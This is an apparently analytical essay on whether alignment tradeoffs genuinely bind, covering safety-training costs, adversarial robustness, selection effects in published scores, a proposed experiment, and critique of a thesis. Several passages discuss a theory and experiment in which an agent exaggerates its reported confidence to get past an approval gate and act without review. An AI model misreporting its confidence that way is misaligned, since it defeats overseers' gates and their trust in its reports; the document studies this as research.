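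*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* removes the part of a safety update that would most harm general performance. Suppose a model has two parameters, the safety data would change them by (3, 1), and general performance worsens fastest in the direction (0, 1). Removing that part leaves a change of (3, 0), which keeps most of the safety training and, for small enough steps, doesn't affect general performance. If the two directions were the same, nothing would be left. A real model has billions of parameters, so an update can usually avoid a few harmful directions, but many small steps can still add up to a loss of general performance.

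Developers can also start earlier, when a model first learns language. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic texts to the training data at that stage and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities. The loss of reasoning ability therefore seems to depend heavily on the method, though the 2025 survey reports a slight loss even with the mitigation methods it reviewed.

### Losses that reasoning tests miss

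An average score can hide what a model has lost. If training makes a model fail 50 questions it used to get right and solve 40 it used to get wrong, its score falls by only 10 questions. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) counts losses and gains separately on grammar questions in many languages. Losses outnumbered gains in all six model families, by a factor of 1.4 to 5. Models lost 8.0% of the questions they had solved in the languages with the most training data, but 25.4% in those with the least. A developer who tested only in English would miss most of these losses.

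These losses come from everything developers do after the first stage of training, not just safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) isolates the loss due to refusing in each language by comparing each model with a copy that lacks the internal signal for refusing. This comparison can't detect abilities that safety training permanently removed, because the copy lacks them too.

Safety training can also make a model's answers less varied and its confidence less reliable. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) describes the loss of variety as built into the usual form of RLHF. As with the divided raters in MaxMin-RLHF, training magnifies small differences in score. If two answers were equally likely before training, score 1.0 and 0.9, and the drift penalty β is 0.02, the trained model gives the first about 148 times as often as the second. That may not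 matter for a maths question, but it is a loss for someone who wants several ideas for a story, and a test with one right answer per question can't detect it.

### What image recognition suggests

Researchers had a similar debate about image classifiers and adversarial examples such as the altered photo of a panda. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 models and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. It fitted a curve to the best of them:

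smallest change that fools the model = (4.3 × ln(1 − accuracy) + 8.5)/100

The formula gives 0.046 at an accuracy of 60% and 0.016 at 80%. Above about 86% it gives a negative number, which is impossible. Classifiers have since passed 90% on the same dataset, so the curve, which described the models of 2018, is not a limit on all models.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved around the same time that the conflict can be unavoidable. They constructed data with two classes, in which one strong feature matches the class 95% of the time and many weak features each differ slightly on average between the classes. Suppose, for example, that there are 400 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.15 in one class and −0.15 in the other. Their mean then indicates the right class about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.3 can make the weak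 features look just like the other class's. A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists this attack but is right only 95% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% accuracy on this data is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

To test whether real images have this structure, Yang and colleagues measured how far apart images of different classes are in four standard datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). Apart from a handful of noisy examples, the distance was three to seven times the largest change that attackers can usually make in such tests. If the distance is more than twice that change, the regions an attacker can reach from images of different classes don't overlap. A classifier can then in principle be perfectly accurate and robust on those images by giving every point in a region the same label as its image. The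 theorem is correct, but these datasets don't satisfy its premise that the classes overlap.

A classifier that exists in principle may still be hard to learn. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the standard robust method of 2018 reached about 87% accuracy on normal images and 46% under attack. By 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 94% and 74%. The best known tradeoff between the two had improved a lot, but ordinary classifiers were above 99% on normal images, about 5 points more accurate than robust ones.

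Bartoldson and colleagues also found that people would get only about 90% right under attack, because some of the altered images no longer fit their original labels. Yang and colleagues had measured distances between unaltered photographs, which doesn't guarantee that every small change leaves a photograph recognisable. So the usual test may require a classifier to give an altered image its original label even when that label no longer fits.

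## What evidence would show that an alignment constraint binds?

A constraint on alignment binds if present designs have reached it, so that any gain on one goal means a loss on another, whatever the method. A proof isn't enough to show this, because designs can be far below the limit a theorem sets, and it isn't necessary, because a limit can be real before anyone derives it. Seven questions help to settle whether a constraint binds. The first four need only reading and algebra, so it makes sense to ask them before paying for any training runs.

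### Questions for pen and paper

1. Is there a proof, and do its definitions match the words in the headline? If so, nobody needs to look for a design that achieves all the goals as defined. If the definitions are narrower than the headline, only the narrower claim has support. For example, a policy that everyone hates can be perfectly "representative" in Sahoo and colleagues' sense, so even a valid proof of their trilemma wouldn't show that robust systems must neglect minorities. If there is no proof, the claim is a hypothesis and the other questions matter more.

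2. Can a design achieve each pair of goals, by the same standard as all three? If one pair is impossible, giving up the third goal gains nothing. The answer can depend on details. Lovén and colleagues proved that an agent behind a gate with a fixed threshold can have any two of helpfulness, calibration and autonomy. But suppose the gate approves a report of 0.9 only 90% of the time. It then sometimes blocks an agent that honestly reports 0.9, so calibration and full autonomy conflict by themselves unless the agent has an action that is certain to succeed.

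3. Which premise would a designer drop first, and at what price? Lovén and colleagues' conflict arises only if the chance of success on some tasks is below the gate's threshold. A designer could lower the threshold from 80% to 60%, and the gate would then approve some actions that fail four times in ten. That is a low price if the team can undo a failed change in a minute, and a high one if the change deletes customers' data. If some premise costs nothing to drop, as with the Lie algebras in physics, the theorem constrains almost nobody.

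4. How fast does the conflict shrink when a goal is relaxed slightly? Suppose an agent's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a gate approves reports of at least 0.8. An honest agent can then act alone on 20% of its tasks. If it may exaggerate by up to 0.05, it can act alone on 25%, so a small relaxation removes only a little of the conflict. A database that is unavailable for one hour a year loses far less. When a tiny relaxation removes nearly all of the conflict, the theorem rules out little more than perfection.

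### Questions that need measurements

5. Do independent measurements trace a frontier? If a constraint binds, the best designs from different teams should lie along one curve, with none beyond it. If they are scattered, most of them have slack. But the choice of measures can create a frontier by arithmetic. If a lab scores safety as the share of requests that a chatbot refuses and usefulness as the share that it answers, the two always add up to 1. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns against testing a system with the same judge or reward model that helped to train it, because shared errors can look like agreement.

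6. Does the frontier stay put when methods, computing power and data change? If it moves outwards, it was only the edge of what people knew how to do, like the loss of reasoning ability under early methods of safety training. If it stays put through many different changes, a real limit becomes more likely.

7. When a designer removes a premise, does the conflict disappear as predicted? Lovén and colleagues' theory has four ingredients: the agent knows something about its own competence, it reports its confidence, a gate acts on the report, and a score rewards accurate reports. The theory predicts no conflict for an agent that lacks one of them, such as a game-playing program that never reports its confidence. If the same conflict appeared there anyway, it would need another explanation.

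*EvalSafetyGap* sorts evidence into four levels. The weakest is a symptom, such as test scores that bunch together. The second is an association between the symptom and how people choose models. The third is an intervention result, where the researcher changes something and observes what happens to the goals. The strongest evidence also explains how the change works and survives tests of rival explanations. Only the last two levels support causal claims, and a curve fitted to existing models doesn't reach either of them.

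### Why published scores mislead

Companies and researchers publish many safety and usefulness scores, which are easy to plot, but the models people get to see are not a random sample.

Suppose safety and usefulness have nothing to do with each other, and each is high or low with equal chance. A quarter of all models are then high on both, a quarter are only safe, a quarter are only useful, and a quarter are neither. Now suppose companies release a model only if it is high on at least one of the two. Among the released models, two thirds are safe and two thirds are useful, but only one third are both. Counting high as 1 and low as 0, the correlation is

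(1/3 − 2/3 × 2/3) / (2/3 × 1/3) = −0.5

Suppose every released model that isn't useful is safe, while only half of the useful ones are. If models with both properties were as easy to build as any other kind, developers faced no tradeoff between usefulness and safety, even though the pattern looks like one.

Publication decisions can also bias the evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that researchers have more reason to publish a successful attack than a failed one, while developers may emphasise the defences they tested and not mention the attacks they never ran.

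The opposite error is also possible, because rising general capability can hide a real tradeoff. Suppose the scores of each model are

usefulness = c + t

safety = c − t

where c is the model's general capability and t is how far its developer leans towards usefulness. At any given capability, each gain in usefulness costs an equal loss in safety. If c and t vary independently, the correlation between the two scores is

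(variance of c − variance of t) / (variance of c + variance of t)

If the standard deviation is 0.2 for c and 0.1 for t, the correlation is 0.03/0.05, or 0.6. Safety and usefulness therefore seem to rise together across developers, even though every developer has to trade one for the other.

Biologists also face this problem. An animal that spends more energy on its young has less left for its own survival, but an animal that finds more food can spend more on both. According to *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites*, a model by van Noordwijk and de Jong predicts a visible tradeoff only if animals differ more in how they divide their resources than in how much they have. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites one meta-analysis in which studies often found little or no sign of the expected tradeoffs, and another in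 which survival and other traits had a positive genetic correlation.

Biologists still believe in the tradeoffs for a reason that doesn't depend on these correlations. *Detecting context dependence in the expression of life history trade‐offs* explains that an individual's resources are limited, and that without tradeoffs natural selection would produce "darwinian demons" that maximise everything at once. The argument applies only partly to AI, because a training run also has a limited budget, but the next run may have a much larger one.

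Large differences in general capability between AI models could easily hide a tradeoff between two goals. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that a single weighted sum of test scores accounts for about half of the variation between models. It also found a median correlation of 0.68 between tests from different categories, compared with 0.79 within a category. Part of the reason, Epoch AI points out, is that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

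Subtracting general capability from the scores can create a tradeoff that isn't there. If an analyst measures capability as the average of a model's safety and usefulness scores, any model above its average on one must be below it on the other by the same amount. Epoch AI's analysis has a similar feature. After general capability, Epoch found a weaker pattern that sets agentic tasks against vision and maths, and named it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Each pattern gives every test a weight, and the method requires the products of the two weights to sum to zero across the tests. The general capability weights are all positive, so some Claudiness weights must be negative. The negative weights therefore aren't evidence that training for agentic tasks made any model worse at maths.

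Small samples make it harder to show that a constraint binds. *EvalSafetyGap* compares ten models, with capability scores between 0.86 and 0.92 and scores for withstanding 100 attack attempts between 0.15 and 0.52. The numbers in its table give a correlation of about 0.2 between the two scores, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.75, which is compatible with a clear tradeoff, no relationship or a strong positive relationship. For eight of the ten models, the score for withstanding attacks is an indirect estimate.

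### An experiment

*Understanding immune function as a pace of life trait requires environmental context* concludes that only experiments could unequivocally reveal the biological tradeoffs it discusses. AI researchers can run such experiments more easily than biologists, because they can train many copies of one model and change only how much weight training gives each goal.

Sahoo and colleagues ask experimentalists to map the limits of their trilemma between representativeness, tractability and robustness. With everyday meanings restored, the claim to test could be that no training method can satisfy very different groups of people and also withstand attacks on a limited budget. Before any training, the team would publish these measures:

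- Representativeness is the approval rate in the least satisfied of five groups. With 1,000 ratings from each group, each rate is accurate to about 3 percentage points.
- Robustness is the share of 3,000 attacks that the model withstands. The attackers have no part in the training, and each of them gets the same number of attempts.
- Tractability is the total cost of a run, including human feedback. The team uses a small budget, one four times as large and one sixteen times as large.

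The team also sets a target for each goal, such as 80% approval and 99% robustness on the small budget. A model counts only if it passes a test of ordinary usefulness, which excludes a chatbot that refuses everything.

All runs start from one base model, so general capability stays roughly constant. The team tries three weights on the least satisfied group and three on withstanding attacks, each at three budgets, and repeats every combination four times, for a total of 108 runs. If the standard deviation across repeats is about 2 percentage points, the difference between two averages of four has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is small enough to detect a 5-point change.

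Changing the weights on the two scores may not reveal the whole frontier. Suppose three designs score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). Whatever the weights, one of the extreme designs has the highest weighted sum, so training would never produce the compromise. The team should therefore add runs that maximise one score while keeping the other above a minimum.

Midway through, the team introduces a new method and repeats all the runs. The new method could combine MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group, with training on attacks. The team chooses it in advance and puts as much effort into tuning the old method, since otherwise the new one might perform better only because of extra tuning.

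In twelve further control runs, the team replaces all the feedback with one group's preferences and varies only the weight on withstanding attacks. If disagreement between groups causes the conflict, the conflict should disappear in these runs.

The best of 108 scores is usually partly due to luck. The team can correct for this by using half of the ratings and attacks to pick the best models and the other half to measure them. The experiment needs more than a million human ratings, which would probably be its main expense.

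| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Withstanding more attacks costs at least 5 points of approval, both methods reach the same curve, a larger budget eases the conflict, and the control shows no conflict | Evidence for a binding constraint of the kind that the trilemma describes |
| The new method scores higher on both goals at the same cost | The old frontier was not a limit, though there may be one further out |
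| A model meets all three targets | The trilemma is false for these targets |
| The conflict is equally strong on every budget | No evidence of a trilemma, because giving up tractability gains nothing, at least up to sixteen times the cost |
| The conflict also appears in the control | Withstanding attacks costs approval even when nobody disagrees, so diversity is not the only cause |

*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that, before comparing models, researchers register the result they expect, the result that would count against it, the rules for excluding data and the required precision. This matters most when a result is close. Lovén and colleagues kept both versions of their two revised tests in a public archive, so readers can check what difference the changes made.

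Even the result in the table's first row would hold only for one base model and two methods. Before calling the constraint general, the team would have to repeat the experiment with a larger model and with methods from other groups.

### Impossibility results as design specifications

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), proposes a stricter standard for such claims. Under this standard, an impossibility result counts as a "design specification" if designers can calculate the boundary from what they know about the system, crossing that boundary reduces performance by a stated amount, and the result specifies what to do instead.

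Guo models this on Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. If a line flips 11% of the bits sent through it at random, Shannon's formula gives it a capacity of half a bit of message per bit sent. With a suitable code, engineers can make errors as rare as they like below that rate, but not above it. An engineer who knows this will send at least two bits for every bit of message and won't look for a code that needs fewer.

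The thesis applies the idea to the number of reasoning steps after which a language model's accuracy collapses. Guo measured this "horizon" in twelve models on three kinds of task and fitted the formula

horizon = 2.74 × ln(layers) × √ln(width)

where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each piece of text. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has a horizon of about 27 steps. Guo's rule is to let a model reason by itself up to the horizon, to check its work repeatedly up to twice the horizon, and to hand longer tasks to an external tool.

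Guo also says that a system would refute a specification by crossing the boundary without incurring the predicted penalty. This is a good criterion because anyone who claims a limit must name a number that others can check. Guo adds that people can then revise the specification, which is reasonable as long as they count the revision as a failure, since otherwise they could move the boundary after every counterexample and never be wrong.

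The horizon shows how hard this standard is to meet. The theorem gives only an upper limit with unspecified constants, and the figure of 27 comes from the fitted formula. Guo accepts that future designs may change the fitted constant without violating the theorem. So a model that reasoned reliably for 60 steps would refute the figure of 27 but not the theorem. The proof in the main chapter also has a gap. It divides a quantity proportional to the model's width by the logarithm of the width, but the result omits the width. Restoring it would make the upper limit for this model hundreds of times higher.

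Guo's claim that no fine-tuning can overcome the horizon has a similar problem. For tasks twice as long as the horizon, the theorem limits accuracy to half the accuracy at the horizon plus half of an unspecified constant. If that constant is 2 or more, the limit is above 100% and excludes nothing. The evidence is that one model gained only 3.2 percentage points from training on 5,000 examples. The horizon is therefore better described as a regularity measured in twelve models, the largest of which has only 13 billion parameters. The fit is also less exact than it looks, because the formula gives about 17.5 steps for GPT-2 Small, while the thesis lists the prediction as 19.5.

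Few impossibility results meet all three of Guo's conditions. Guo counts Arrow's theorem as a precedent, but the theorem doesn't measure how much a voting rule loses by violating one of Arrow's conditions. Chouldechova's equation quantifies the conflict between fairness criteria. Sahoo and colleagues' bound contains an undefined constant, so nobody can calculate where it starts to apply.

Of the alignment trilemmas, the one by Lovén and colleagues comes closest to having evidence that its constraint binds. With a task reward of 1, they predict that an agent will exaggerate once the ratio of the autonomy weight to the calibration weight exceeds the square of the gap between its true chance of success and the threshold. Their experiment confirmed that exaggeration rises with the autonomy weight, but it couldn't show where exaggeration starts on most tasks. The smallest ratio they tried above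 zero was 0.25, which at a threshold of 0.7 is past the predicted starting point for any task with a true chance between 0.2 and 0.7. Trying ratios between 0 and 0.25 would be an easy and much more precise test.

### How much does failure to escape prove?

Suppose ten teams try to get past a frontier and all of them fail. We would expect this if the limit is real. But if there is no limit and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, all ten would still fail 60% of the time. Someone who started with even odds that the limit is real should now put the probability at only 63%. It would take 58 failures in total to raise it to 95%.

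Real attempts to get around a constraint are also rarely independent. Ten variants of RLHF share most of their weaknesses, so their failure is weaker evidence that the constraint binds than the failure of ten different ideas would be. People may also be searching among the wrong kinds of approach, since none of the physicists who found a way around the Coleman-Mandula theorem was trying to find one.

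A developer can still have good reason to respect a limit that nobody has proved. Suppose a company can pay 5 million dollars to have people review what its agent does. If honest reporting and full autonomy really do conflict, going without review will lead to an accident that costs 100 million dollars. Review is then worth paying for if there is more than a 5% chance that the conflict is real, and ten failed attempts to escape it are more than enough to justify believing the chance is that high.

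This argument supports acting as if the constraint were real, which is different from believing that it is. It is strongest when an accident would be irreversible and the precaution takes little time or money. It also doesn't apply equally to every goal. A developer who thinks that safety and usefulness conflict could cite the same unproved limit as a reason to accept less safety, much as Sahoo and colleagues fear that developers will use their trilemma to excuse bias. The company in the example should keep the review and fund more attempts to make it unnecessary.
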